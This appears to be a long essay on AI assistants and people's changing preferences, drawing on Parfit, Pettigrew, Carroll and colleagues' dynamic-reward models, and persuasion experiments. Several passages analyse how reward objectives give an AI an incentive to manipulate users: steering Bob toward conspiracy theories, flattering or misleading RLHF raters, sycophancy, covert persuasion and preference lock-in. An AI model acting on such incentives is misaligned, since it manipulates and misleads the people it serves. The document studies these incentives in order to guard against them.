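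How a system should use a person's inconsistent answers depends on why they differ. Averaging many answers removes slips, and giving more weight to recent answers tracks a lasting change. Neither method helps when there is a gap in the person's preferences. A system that always trusts the latest answer will treat someone with a gap as someone who keeps changing their mind.

### Past, present and future wishes

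When an assistant knows that someone's preferences have really changed, it still has to decide which ones to act on. The obvious choice is the present ones. Some philosophers defend this choice by arguing that our values are opinions about what is objectively valuable, so our latest opinion should guide us because it already takes into account whatever we knew before. This is plausible for someone whose preferences changed after thinking hard about kidney patients, but much less so for someone who has stopped liking rock music.

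Derek Parfit raised a difficulty for the view that only current preferences count. As a young man he wanted above all to be a poet. Unlike a desire for lunch, which gives no reason to eat once the hunger has gone, this desire was not conditional on his continuing to have it. He later lost the desire, and asked whether it still gave him a reason to write poems. The philosopher Richard Brandt nevertheless thought it would be strange to decide what to do for oneself partly on the basis of what one wanted ten years ago.

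Pettigrew disagrees with Brandt. His character Blandine spent years preparing for a life in music, giving up time with her friends to practise and study. Her work has won her a university place, but two weeks ago she lost interest in music and decided to study physics. Pettigrew compares her to a woman whose grandmother made sacrifices for her education and hoped she would go to university. He thinks the granddaughter is obliged to give that hope some weight, and that Blandine is likewise obliged to give some weight to what her earlier self wanted.

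But the grandmother never gave up her hope, whereas Blandine gave up music. Pettigrew replies that the earlier Blandine was a separate self who kept her values for as long as she existed. This will not persuade anyone who doubts that people consist of separate selves.

Parfit's own view of personal identity gives the idea some support. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) holds that being the same person over time consists in psychological and physical connections, which come in degrees. If the connections are weak enough, we may regard someone as a different self, less bound by earlier promises. The same view can be a reason to honor earlier wishes. In another of Parfit's examples, a young Russian nobleman who will inherit land signs a document giving it to the peasants. Only his wife can cancel the document, and he makes her promise never to do so, even if he later asks.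 Parfit thinks the older man may be too different from the younger one to release her from the promise. If that is right, an assistant with a standing instruction might sometimes have to refuse when the person who gave it asks to cancel it.

Before refusing, the assistant would have to know whether the person has changed or is only tempted. Pettigrew contrasts two dying people who ask for a priest. Bill, a lifelong atheist, asks out of terror, and Pettigrew thinks his values have not changed but have stopped guiding what he does. Brenda converted days earlier, before the car accident that is killing her, and her request reflects what she now values. The distinction seems right, but Bill and Brenda could ask in exactly the same words. Alice's request for fast food raises the same difficulty.

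Future preferences matter too, and they may depend on the choice itself. Krister Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, imagines someone who will prefer being single if they marry, and will prefer being married if they stay single. Suppose that after marrying they would rate marriage 6 and single life 7, and that after staying single they would rate single life 3 and marriage 5. Bykvist argues that we should count only how someone feels about a life while leading it. We would then compare 6 for marriage with 3 for single life, which favours marriage.

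Brian Hedden argues, more radically, in *Time-slice rationality* that when we judge whether someone is rational, the relation between a person now and the same person later is not importantly different from the relation between two people. *Reasons without Persons* concludes that how you are at other times plays no special role in what rationality requires of you now. On this view, you may care about your later self, just as you may care about your neighbour, but rationality does not require you to give your later preferences special weight.

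This seems too permissive about people who never finish anything. A review of *Reasons without Persons* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* discusses Carrie, who wants a degree but keeps changing her mind about what to study. Hedden can still call her irrational, because at any moment her wish for a degree conflicts with her failure to settle on a subject. But suppose she is wholly committed to medicine one month and to music the next, and never expects to switch. Her desires then fit together at every moment, but she still never gets the degree.

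### A weighted sum over selves

Pettigrew's own proposal is a compromise between these views. He treats a person as something like a university, which lasts through time but also has members who can disagree. The members are the person's past, present and future selves. The value of an option a is

V(a) = Σₛ P(s) · [α₁U₁(a, s) + α₂U₂(a, s) + … + αₙUₙ(a, s)],

where s is a way things might turn out, including how the person's values might develop, and P(s) is how likely the person now thinks it is if they choose a. Uᵢ is the utility function of the self at time i, and αᵢ is that self's weight. The weights add up to 1. Only the present self's beliefs count, because they already take account of earlier evidence. Pettigrew sees no similar reason to count only the present self's values.

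*Choosing for Changing Selves I* includes the example of deciding whether to emigrate. Suppose moving abroad appeals strongly to Ines now, but she expects to care more about family and old friends as she gets older.

| Option | Present self | Later self | Equal weights | 0.4 present, 0.6 later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | 10 | 2 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Stay | 3 | 8 | 5.5 | 6.0 |

If w is the weight on the present self, moving scores 2 + 8w and staying scores 8 − 5w, so moving scores higher when w is above 6/13, or about 0.46. Equal weights therefore favour moving, but a weight of 0.4 on the present self and 0.6 on the other self favours staying.

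The later scores belong to two possible future selves. The 2 is how Ines would rate life abroad after moving, and the 8 is how she would rate life at home after staying. Suppose that, after moving, she would rate life at home at 1. She would then be glad she had moved, but Pettigrew's method does not use that rating. It compares her 2 with the 8 she would give if she had stayed. This agrees with Bykvist's principle that what matters is how you feel about the life you are actually leading.

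Paul objects that people cannot know such scores until they have lived the life being scored. Pettigrew's formula can allow for this by giving each possible score a probability. Suppose Ines thinks she might come to love life abroad and rate it 9 instead of 2. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the formula favors moving if the chance of that is above about 19%. A rough estimate might be enough for Ines, but she would be estimating how likely she is to have feelings she has never had.

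The scales are a more serious problem. Halving all the numbers in a utility function doesn't change the preferences it represents, but it can change the result when we combine that function with another. If we halve the later scores to 1 for moving and 4 for staying, weights of 0.4 and 0.6 give 4.6 for moving and 3.6 for staying. This reverses the recommendation, although neither self's preferences have changed. The method therefore needs a way to compare how strongly different selves feel. Scoring every self's best outcome as 1 and worst outcome as 0 would put them on a common scale, but this assumes they all care equally about the difference between best and worst.

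### What could fix the weights

If we give each self equal weight, the result depends on how we count selves. Suppose Ines keeps her present values for two years and then lives with new ones for eighteen. If we count one self for each year, her present values get a tenth of the weight, and staying wins by 7.5 to 2.8. Moving wins if we count one self for each set of values.

Pettigrew has other reasons for rejecting a requirement of equal weights. People would feel alienated from decisions that gave as much weight to a barely recognisable self fifty years away as to their present self. Equal weights can also reward giving in. Suppose someone can either fight an oppressive system or learn to accept it. Their present and later selves would both rate fighting 6, while acceptance would get 4 from the present self and 10 from the later one. With equal weights, acceptance wins with an average of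 7 against 6. Pettigrew calls some results of this kind monstrous. Giving no weight to selves with impermissible values would avoid the worst of them, but not the cases where people sell out in ways that are merely disappointing.

He suggests instead that we give more weight to selves with whom we have stronger connections. Connections can come from shared memories and beliefs, which usually fade with time, or from sacrifices that one self made for another, as in Blandine's case. They can also come from shared values, which is why Fernando may bind himself now to give to charity. His retired self will object, but that objection carries less weight because his values will have changed so much by then.

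This last idea can make moving abroad score higher for Ines when it would turn out worse for her. Suppose that life abroad would be even worse than she expected, so that her later self would rate it 0 instead of 2. Her later self would then be further from her present enthusiasm, so the rule might cut the later self's weight from 0.5 to 0.3, and the score for moving would rise from 6 to 7. Discounting a later self's different ideals may be reasonable, but it is hard to accept that her misery should count for less because it is greater. A rule based on shared values would need to distinguish different ideals from misery, or reduce the weights slowly enough that a lower rating never raises the score.

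Pettigrew concludes that rationality places few limits on the weights, and offers these considerations to help people set their own. An assistant therefore cannot calculate the right weights from Ines's preferences at different times. It could ask her, but she may find any weight on her present self from 0.4 to 0.6 acceptable. That range includes the turning point of 0.46, so moving is better on some acceptable weights and staying is better on others. Ines then has a gap between moving and staying, even though each of her selves has complete preferences.

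A person's successive selves may also each have incomplete preferences. Pettigrew tentatively suggests listing every acceptable combination of utility functions for these selves and taking the weighted sum for each. This keeps all the gaps in their preferences, so the assistant still needs one of the rules for incomplete preferences to choose between the options that remain.

Changing weights can also cost a person money. Someone who usually favours their present self will favour a different self next year. Pettigrew gives a smaller example. A friend has spare tickets for two musicals. In the morning you pay a little to get *Hamilton* instead of a free ticket for *In the Heights*, and in the afternoon you pay a little more to swap it for *In the Heights*, which you could have had for nothing. The loss resembles the one from a money pump, but you have a clear preference each time. Pettigrew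 denies that this makes you irrational, because any fixed preference that avoided the loss would sometimes lead to a worse choice by your own standards at the time. An assistant that expected the change could still mention it before paying for the first ticket.

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Christine Korsgaard (1989) gives a reason to doubt that a person's selves are separate parties. She supposes that Parfit is right and there is no deep sense in which I am identical to whoever will occupy my body in the future. She argues that I still have practical reasons to regard that person as the same agent as me. I have only one body to act with, so I have to settle my conflicts and act as one agent. And much of what I do makes sense only as part of a plan that takes years.

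On this view, Ines should not treat her later self as a voter who has already given life abroad a 2. Whether she is happy there may depend on whether she learns the language and makes friends, and she is more likely to do both if she thinks of the move as a project she will carry through herself. This is a good objection to treating the later scores as fixed. It is weaker against the weighted sum as a whole, since Pettigrew also regards a person as one enduring agent, and people's values can change however committed they were. An assistant that accepted Korsgaard's view would have a reason to help Ines carry out her plan through a lonely first winter. It would still need to judge when the plan had stopped being hers, which would require deciding how much her earlier commitment should count against what she wants now.

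## Choosing an objective when the AI can change what the person wants

Ines can only guess how she will feel about life abroad, and an assistant that helps her settle in can change how she feels. It might introduce her to people who share her interests, or it might praise the new city every evening until she stops missing home. Telling the assistant to satisfy her preferences does not determine what it should do, because her preferences will depend on what it does.

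Carroll and colleagues developed a formal model for such cases. Engineers usually describe step-by-step choice with a Markov decision process, which consists of possible situations, possible actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and one reward function. In a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, the person can change as well as the situation. It has five parts:

- the situations s that can arise
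- the person's possible cognitive states, each written θ (theta), which cover whatever affects how they rate the AI's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and moods
- the actions a that the AI can take
- a rule that gives the probability of each next situation and next cognitive state, given the present ones and the AI's action
- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state

A reward function in this model can score steps that the person would live through in a different cognitive state. This is realistic, since a sober person can have firm views about how a friend should treat them when they are drunk. Two of a person's reward functions can therefore score the same step differently. A DR-MDP has normative ambiguity when no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

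The model has no criterion for which changes matter. Someone who has just eaten breakfast wants a second one less, and reward learning might record this as a new reward function. Carroll and colleagues think that changes in hunger and belief should generally not count, but doubt that developers can reliably distinguish them from changes in preferences.

To say whether an AI has influenced someone, we need to know how they would have developed without it. The model's baseline is a policy of doing nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of their later cognitive states compared with this baseline. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best by that objective influences the person. Such an incentive is not always bad, since this definition of influence covers a tutor whose lessons make a pupil love history. It also covers side effects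 that nobody intended. The baseline can be hard to define for a system such as a news feed, which has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, the AI can show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him with his natural outlook or returns him to it. His two reward functions score these actions as follows.

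| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's natural reward function | 10 | −100 |
| His reward function once influenced | −100 | 100 |

With his natural outlook, Bob doesn't want the AI to ever show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. Once influenced, he wants it to always show them. No policy is best by both his natural and his influenced preferences, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

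Suppose the AI scores each step by the reward function Bob has at that step. Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H. If the AI shows him conspiracy theories every time, natural Bob scores the first push at −100 and influenced Bob scores each later one at 100, so the total is

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200.

| Number of steps | Do nothing | Influence Bob at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
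| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |
| 365 | 3,650 | 36,300 |

Influence scores higher when 90H is greater than 200, which is true from three steps onwards. Over a year of daily use, it scores about ten times as high.

Changing −100 to −1,000, in case Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, only delays the result, because influence still wins once the horizon reaches 13 steps. Natural Bob could make his objection stronger whenever the horizon gets longer, but influenced Bob could respond by increasing his enthusiasm. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and point out that it would never settle.

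The result also depends on how we scale each self's scores, as it does in Pettigrew's weighted sum over selves. If we divide all of influenced Bob's scores by ten, influence earns 10H − 110, which is always less than 10H.

The same numbers can describe a happier case. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energized, she scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and Bob's AI to leave him alone, but any rule based only on the numbers must treat the two cases alike. A designer could add more information, such as whether the AI misled the person, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could include everything relevant, and a general-purpose assistant would encounter many such cases that its designers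 never considered.

### Seven ways to add up the rewards

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and use a second character, Derek, to show how they differ. Derek, whom they adapt from an example of Parfit's, has a great ambition to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He pursues it only if the AI encourages him. When he lives as a poet, he dislikes it and scores each step at −10.

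In the table, r(θ, t) is the score that the reward function for θ gives to step t. The person's cognitive state at step t is θₜ, starting at θ₀ and ending at θ_H. Σ sums over all steps, and the AI maximizes the expected sum when outcomes are uncertain. Bob starts with his natural outlook and Derek with his ambition. Bob has at least three steps ahead of him.

| Objective | What the AI maximizes | Best policy for Bob | Best policy for Derek |
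|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r(θₜ, t) | Influence him | Do nothing |
| Final reward | Σ r(θ_H, t) | Influence him | Encourage him until the last step, then stop |
| Initial reward | Σ r(θ₀, t) | Do nothing | Encourage him |
| Natural-shifts reward | Σ r(θ, t), averaged over the θ he would probably have at step t if the AI did nothing | Do nothing | Encourage him |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r(θₜ, t), using only policies that do not influence him | Do nothing | Do nothing |
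| Myopic reward | r(θₜ, t), for one step at a time | Do nothing | Encourage him |
| Privileged reward | Σ r(θ*, t), for one chosen θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | No sum: every θ must score the policy at least as high as doing nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |

The idea behind **real-time reward** is that each moment should be judged by the preferences the person has at the time. An AI with this objective would spare Derek years of unhappiness, but it would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The objective can even conflict with every reward function the person could have. Suppose a person scores the AI doing nothing at 5 and influencing them at 0, but after being influenced would score these at 25 and 20. Doing nothing scores higher under both reward functions. Over ten steps, however, doing nothing earns 50, while influencing the person for nine steps and stopping at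 the last earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. Scores learned from choices and ratings show what a person would pick, so the higher total need not mean that the person is happier. If the scores did measure happiness, a defender could argue that the influenced person is better off.

**Final reward** lets the person's final self judge the whole course of events, on the theory that people judge best in hindsight. This constrains the AI even less, because earlier objections don't count. Influencing Bob is worthwhile even over a single step, since the influenced Bob scores the influence at 100. The AI keeps Derek writing poetry until the last step and then stops, which restores his ambition. He then looks back with approval on years he disliked at the time.

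**Initial reward** protects Bob if he starts with his natural outlook, because the AI gains nothing from creating selves whose opinions it ignores. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the AI still has a reason to influence him. The best policy is then to keep him a conspiracy theorist, and to pull him back if he recovers by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Collecting fresh ratings and retraining the AI would not necessarily help, because Bob would ask for more of the same.

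An AI can also change someone by serving their initial wishes, as in Derek's case. Derek wants to be a poet, but living as one turns him into someone who dislikes it. The AI keeps encouraging him because it counts only his first reward function, even though a hundred steps as an unhappy poet total −1,000 by his own scores at the time. Derek knew poetry might not make him happy and wanted it regardless, which is a good reason to help him start and to help him through a bad month, but a poor reason to go on indefinitely after his aims have changed.

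**Natural-shifts reward** is meant to avoid lock-in by using the standards the person would have developed without the AI. Bob would have kept his natural outlook, so the AI leaves him alone. But Derek would have kept his ambition, so the AI judges outcomes only by his ambitious self's standards and encourages him just as before. And if Bob were going to become a conspiracy theorist even without the AI, the AI would come to serve that outlook too.

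**Constrained real-time reward** directly forbids the AI from influencing the person. This protects both men, but it also rules out much useful influence, because a tutor or a therapy chatbot is useful largely for the changes it brings about. Taken literally, the constraint forbids even a tiny change in the probabilities of the person's later states. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues study, it allows the AI only to do nothing.

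**Myopic reward** makes the AI look only one step ahead, so it cannot plan to change someone for the sake of later reward. The AI leaves Bob alone if he has not been influenced, but it shows him more conspiracy theories if he already has been, and it gives Derek his encouragement.

**Privileged reward** suits someone who is confident that one reward function is right, perhaps because it corrects for the person's biases. It is fine if the choice is good, but somebody has to choose between tired Diana and energized Diana. The AI can also change the self it is meant to serve, as when the designers choose ambitious Derek and the AI turns him into unhappy Derek.

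Carroll and colleagues argue that an engineer cannot avoid choosing among these objectives by treating the person's cognitive state as part of the situation that a single reward function scores. If the function scores each step by the person's state at that step, it is equivalent to real-time reward. Otherwise, someone must still decide whose judgement counts at each step. They also prove that an ordinary reward function can reproduce any of the sums above if it takes the whole history into account, so the difficulty is choosing an objective rather than expressing one.

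### Giving every possible self a veto

The eighth objective, ParetoUD, does not require anyone to decide which self is right. The letters UD stand for "unambiguous desirability". If EU_θ(π) is the expected total score of policy π by the reward function for θ, a policy is unambiguously desirable when

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(do nothing) for every θ.

From the policies that pass, ParetoUD takes one that is Pareto optimal, with the person's possible reward functions as the objectives.

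ParetoUD works much like Bewley's rule of keeping the status quo unless an alternative is better, with possible selves in place of the traveller's acceptable weights. It never compares how strongly different selves feel, so rescaling one self's scores makes no difference. It also allows influence that every self would welcome. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor's stuck self and both future selves agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career. But ParetoUD gives no reason to prefer one career over the other, so it does not fully specify what the AI should do.

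For Bob, only doing nothing passes the rule. A single push lowers his ten-step total from 100 to −10 under his natural reward function. It raises the total from −1,000 to −800 under his influenced function, but the rule does not let one self's gain make up for another's loss. Doing nothing always passes, because the rule compares every policy with doing nothing, and it may be the only policy that passes.

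The more selves a person could have, the more likely it is that one of them will object and the AI will have to do nothing. An exercise coach could have the approval of 99 possible selves and still have to stay silent because the hundredth would rather not exercise. In the model, a self counts if any policy of the AI could produce it, however bad that policy is. A more persuasive AI can produce more selves, so a very persuasive one might be allowed to do almost nothing. Designers could ignore the selves that only manipulation would produce, but then they would need to define manipulation.

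Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system can do nothing unambiguously good, its designers should ask whether to build it at all. This seems right for a feed that might turn people into conspiracy theorists. It is less convincing for Diana's trainer, because leaving her on the sofa also has a downside, and ParetoUD's starting point already includes that downside.

### Long and short horizons

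Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of the result about Bob. Their theorem covers cases with a finite number of situations, two possible reward functions, no chance events and a change that cannot be undone. If the AI can earn a higher long-run average reward per step after influencing the person than it ever could without influencing them, then every policy that is best by real-time reward influences the person, provided the horizon is long enough.

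The proof works because the loss from changing someone is fixed, while the gain grows with time. If influence loses C in total and gains g at every step, it produces a net gain once H is greater than C/g. The theorem does not strictly cover Bob, whose outlook recovers when the AI stops, but the arithmetic is the same, with C = 200 and g = 90.

Bob is unusually easy to convert, so suppose instead that each push has only a 1% chance of working. A push yields 110 less than doing nothing, and a success adds 90 at every remaining step. With n steps left after the push, it is worth trying when 0.01 × 90 × n exceeds 110, so n must be at least 123. When influence is weaker, pushing takes more steps to become worthwhile, but the incentive remains if Bob keeps using the system long enough.

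Shortening the horizon helps prevent this kind of influence, since an AI that plans only two steps ahead does not influence Bob. But some influence is rewarded immediately and does harm later. For example, a misleading headline gets a click today but makes the reader trust the site less tomorrow. A recommender that looks one step ahead will choose the headline, while one that looks further ahead can learn to avoid it. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon might also let the recommender learn how to addict people.

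Some influence yields more total reward than leaving the person alone, but only at intermediate horizons. In another of the paper's examples, the AI gets a reward of 1 per step if it leaves the person alone. If it influences them, it gets −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step and eventually becoming negative. The AI cannot stop once it has begun. After five steps, influence has a total reward of 4, compared with 5 for leaving the person alone. Influence is ahead from the sixth step to the fifteenth and behind from the sixteenth on. A designer would have to know this pattern in advance to choose a safe horizon.

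How far ahead a system optimizes is not always obvious. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. It considered only one choice at a time, but its predictions included the effects of later recommendations. Engineers can deploy such a system, record how long people watch, retrain it on the records and repeat. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, this leads to the same policy as training with a long horizon. Real predictions are less accurate and real users keep changing, so it is unclear how close any actual recommender comes to that policy.

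### What common training methods resemble

Developers implicitly choose one of these objectives when they decide who rates what, and when. Training a recommender system to maximize clicks over time resembles maximizing real-time reward, since users click according to what they want at that moment. Training a chatbot to maximize its total score from a thumbs up or down after every reply would be similar. If users instead rated only the whole conversation at the end, the objective would be closer to final reward.

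Standard RLHF resembles either final reward or myopic reward, depending on what counts as a step. A rater judges an answer after reading all of it, when the answer may already have affected their judgement. If each word or word fragment is a step, this is like final reward, and the model has an incentive to win the rater over by flattery, by sounding authoritative or by hiding information. If each reply is a step, RLHF is closer to myopic reward, because training considers only the next reply. In both cases the incentive is to influence the rater, who is often not the person the AI will later serve.

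Developers optimize for initial reward when they first learn a person's preferences and then train the AI on long simulated conversations. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained this way for Charlie, who at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot learns to encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would later have questioned them.

These comparisons are approximate because they assume that the AI can infer a person's cognitive state from the situation, that different people change in similar ways, and that the training covers the full range of people and situations. Real training mixes ratings from many people in many moods. Carroll and colleagues liken the result to a privileged reward function that no one deliberately chose, and see little reason to expect it to strike the right balance.

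### Evidence that AI systems change people's views

The model shows when influencing a person would increase an AI's reward, but not how easily an AI can change what a real person wants. Carroll and colleagues mention two documented problems that fit their analysis: clickbait in recommender systems and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them) in language models. Both suggest that systems learn to exploit the people who supply their rewards. Neither shows that people's preferences changed, because a flattered rater can give a higher score and still want the same things.

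Persuasion experiments come closer. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites one in which brief conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. This is the reverse of what happened to Bob. But in nearly all such experiments, researchers pay people to discuss an assigned topic with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, whereas ordinary users choose what to talk about.

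Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built their own chatbot platform and recruited registered voters from three US states. After four weeks in which people got used to the platform, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks:

- One group had a chatbot that argued against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.
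- Another group had an ordinary chatbot throughout.
- The remaining group had an ordinary chatbot and then, at the end, one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that in a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted 21% of votes and the covert campaign 1%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards.

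Five weeks into the covert campaign, only a third of the group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, which raised the final share to 60%. Even so, the subject came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

The effect was small only partly because some people never heard the argument. Adjusting for them raises the estimate to just 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but their views did not change any more. A passing mention probably just doesn't persuade people much. Sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

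For Bob's AI, this suggests that one push will rarely convert anyone. The model of Bob also leaves out the possibility that pushing may drive users away. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. An AI that loses its users also loses the later rewards that would have made persuading them worthwhile.

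The experiment provides less evidence about what training would produce, because the chatbot followed a fixed, deliberately restrained instruction and did not learn from its successes. A system trained to maximize long-run reward would keep doing whatever worked. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that further training can make models more persuasive, and that their instruction may understate what a determined company could do.

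### From political opinions to personal preferences

A person's view of basic income is a poor substitute for their taste in holidays or their choice of career. Some of the differences make it easier for an AI to influence the person, and others make it harder. The most important difference is probably how often the AI has an opportunity to persuade. Political topics are rare in everyday conversations with a chatbot. On the researchers' platform, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%. A traveller, by contrast, asks a travel assistant about holidays and expects a recommendation. The assistant also chooses which cities to mention first and how to describe them. This is closer to the open conversation than to the covert campaign, except that the traveller may not realize that anyone is trying to persuade them.

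Another part of the study gives some support to this view. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to present it favourably or to give a balanced account. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. Attitudes to social media are not the same as a wish to use it, but they are closer to personal life than views on government policy are.

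Experience may protect some personal preferences from an AI's influence. If an assistant talks someone into a beach holiday, they find out within a week whether they enjoy it, whereas few people ever test their opinion of basic income. A lifelong dislike of broccoli might also be harder to change than an opinion of basic income, which the researchers chose partly because many people have no settled view of it. Experience offers the least protection for decisions such as choosing a career or moving abroad, where it comes late and may change the standards by which the person judges it.

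The persuasion results show that AI systems can alter people's judgements, but not that they can alter what people fundamentally care about. Someone who hears a new argument for basic income may want the same things as before and have a new belief about how to get them. A DR-MDP counts this as a change in the reward function if the person now rates the AI's actions differently.

### Assistants that hold people to their past

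Bob's AI pushes him somewhere new. Tomašev and colleagues examine the opposite danger, that a personalized assistant will keep people as they were. Their results come from equations and simulations, and they collected no data on real users. In the simplest version, a person's values V move towards whatever suits their surroundings, E, while an assistant that has learned the person's past values, M, pulls them back:

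change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M).

Here w is how fast the person adapts, α is how strongly the assistant influences them, and λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture of them. If the surroundings change at a steady speed v, the person ends up following at a constant distance of

(v / w) · (1 + α / λ).

Without the assistant, α is 0 and the distance is v/w. At the paper's default settings, α and λ are both 0.1, and the assistant doubles that distance. If α rises to 0.4 while λ stays at 0.1, the distance is five times v/w. An assistant that learns faster does less harm, so raising λ to 0.4 as well brings the distance back to twice v/w.

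The person may not notice the problem, because the distance between their values and the assistant's picture of them is v/λ, which does not depend on α. An assistant that strongly holds someone back therefore appears to fit them as well as one that hardly affects them. In simulations of a sudden large change in the surroundings, a population with weak assistants (α = 0.1) adapted quickly, while one with strong assistants (α = 0.5) stayed badly adapted and kept using the assistants.

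This resembles the lock-in that initial reward produces, but it can happen even if the assistant has no incentive to keep people the same. An out-of-date picture of them and some influence over them are enough to cause it. Under steady change, it is also less severe than true lock-in, because the person still changes as fast as their surroundings but lags further behind them.

How much this matters in practice depends on α, which the researchers assume rather than measure. The persuasion experiment does not give a value for α, because its chatbot argued against people's views, while a personalized assistant would mostly agree with them. People may accept agreement more easily than argument and be less likely to notice it.

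Tomašev and colleagues propose assistants that reduce their pull and update faster when someone has fallen behind. To do this, an assistant must know how the person ought to change. Their model assumes that the person's surroundings set the right direction, which they acknowledge is not always true. If respect for human rights were eroding, they note, an assistant that held people to their earlier values might protect them. Similarly, if Bob's new friends are conspiracy theorists, an assistant that adapted quickly to them would help him become one too.

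## Informed preferences, higher-order preferences and legitimate change

Bob might never have become a conspiracy theorist if he had known that someone had invented the evidence. A designer could tell the AI to serve his informed preferences, meaning what he would want with better information and more reflection. This is one version of the privileged-reward objective, with an informed Bob as the self whose judgement counts. It is attractive because the standard still comes from Bob, so the designer does not have to decide what is good for him.

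### Separating wants from beliefs

An AI can correct for false beliefs that influence someone's preferences only if it can distinguish what the person wants from what they believe. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a method for this. An action that looks like a mistake may make sense given what the person wrongly expects it to do. The method first uses a person's actions on tasks with known goals to estimate the beliefs about the controls that make those actions most probable. It then uses those beliefs to infer the person's goals on new tasks. Twelve people tried it while playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The system inferred where each player wanted the craft to go next and chose the action that would actually take it there.

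The method needs known goals because the same behaviour can fit many combinations of goals and beliefs. Reddy and colleagues found that learning both together was usually too difficult in practice. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) infers both at once, but it assumes the person knows their surroundings perfectly, so it doesn't cover people who are mistaken about them.

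Suppose a tenant rents a flat above a nightclub. Before she chose it, her assistant thought there was a 70% chance that she minded noise. It expected her to pick this flat 10% of the time if she minded noise and knew about the nightclub, and 80% of the time otherwise.

| What the assistant assumes | Chance that she minds noise, given her choice |
|---|---|
| She knew about the nightclub | 23% |
| There was a 50% chance that she knew | 57% |
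| She did not know | 70% |

The assistant's conclusion about what she wants depends mostly on what it assumes she knew. It could settle that by asking her.

An assistant that knows both what a person wants and what she believes can easily correct for a false belief. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of Miriam, who values getting vaccinated according to how much she expects it to lower her chance of flu. Suppose she would accept the side effects if the vaccine lowered that chance by at least 3 percentage points, but she believes it lowers it by only 1. If the true reduction is 5 points, her informed preference is to get vaccinated, although she cares about flu as much as before.

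People may also not know what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a person whose tastes are fixed but who has to discover them by trying things, such as different ways of arranging a desk. The assistant sees which arrangement the person asks for, but not how much they enjoy it.

An assistant that treats a person's most frequent request as their preference can make a mistake permanent. Suppose someone knows that their old desk gives them a good day 60% of the time. A standing desk would give them one 80% of the time, but they don't know that yet. They try it, and each day they use whichever desk has the better average so far. There is a 20% chance that the first day is bad and they go back to the old desk. There is also a 16% chance that the first day is good and the second is bad, which lowers the standing desk's average to 50%,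 so they go back then. In total, 36% of such people return to the worse desk within two days, and an assistant that copies their usual request will keep them there.

Chan and colleagues prove that a different assistant can succeed if the person asks most often for whatever has the best average so far. This assistant makes the person try every option occasionally, but less and less often, and otherwise follows their most frequent request. Someone who chooses badly on their own can be easier to help than someone who chooses well. A person who repeats a choice after a good day and switches after a bad one never settles on the best desk, but the assistant can tell from each request exactly how the previous day went.

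The proofs assume that a person's tastes stay fixed. If trying things changes what someone likes, an assistant built on this model will mistake tastes it helped create for tastes the person already had.

### The ideal adviser

A more ambitious version uses the preferences a person would have if they knew everything relevant and reasoned without error. The philosopher Peter Railton refined this by asking what this ideal self would want the actual person to want. A fully informed Ines would already speak the language of her new country and not need lessons, but she would want the actual Ines to take them.

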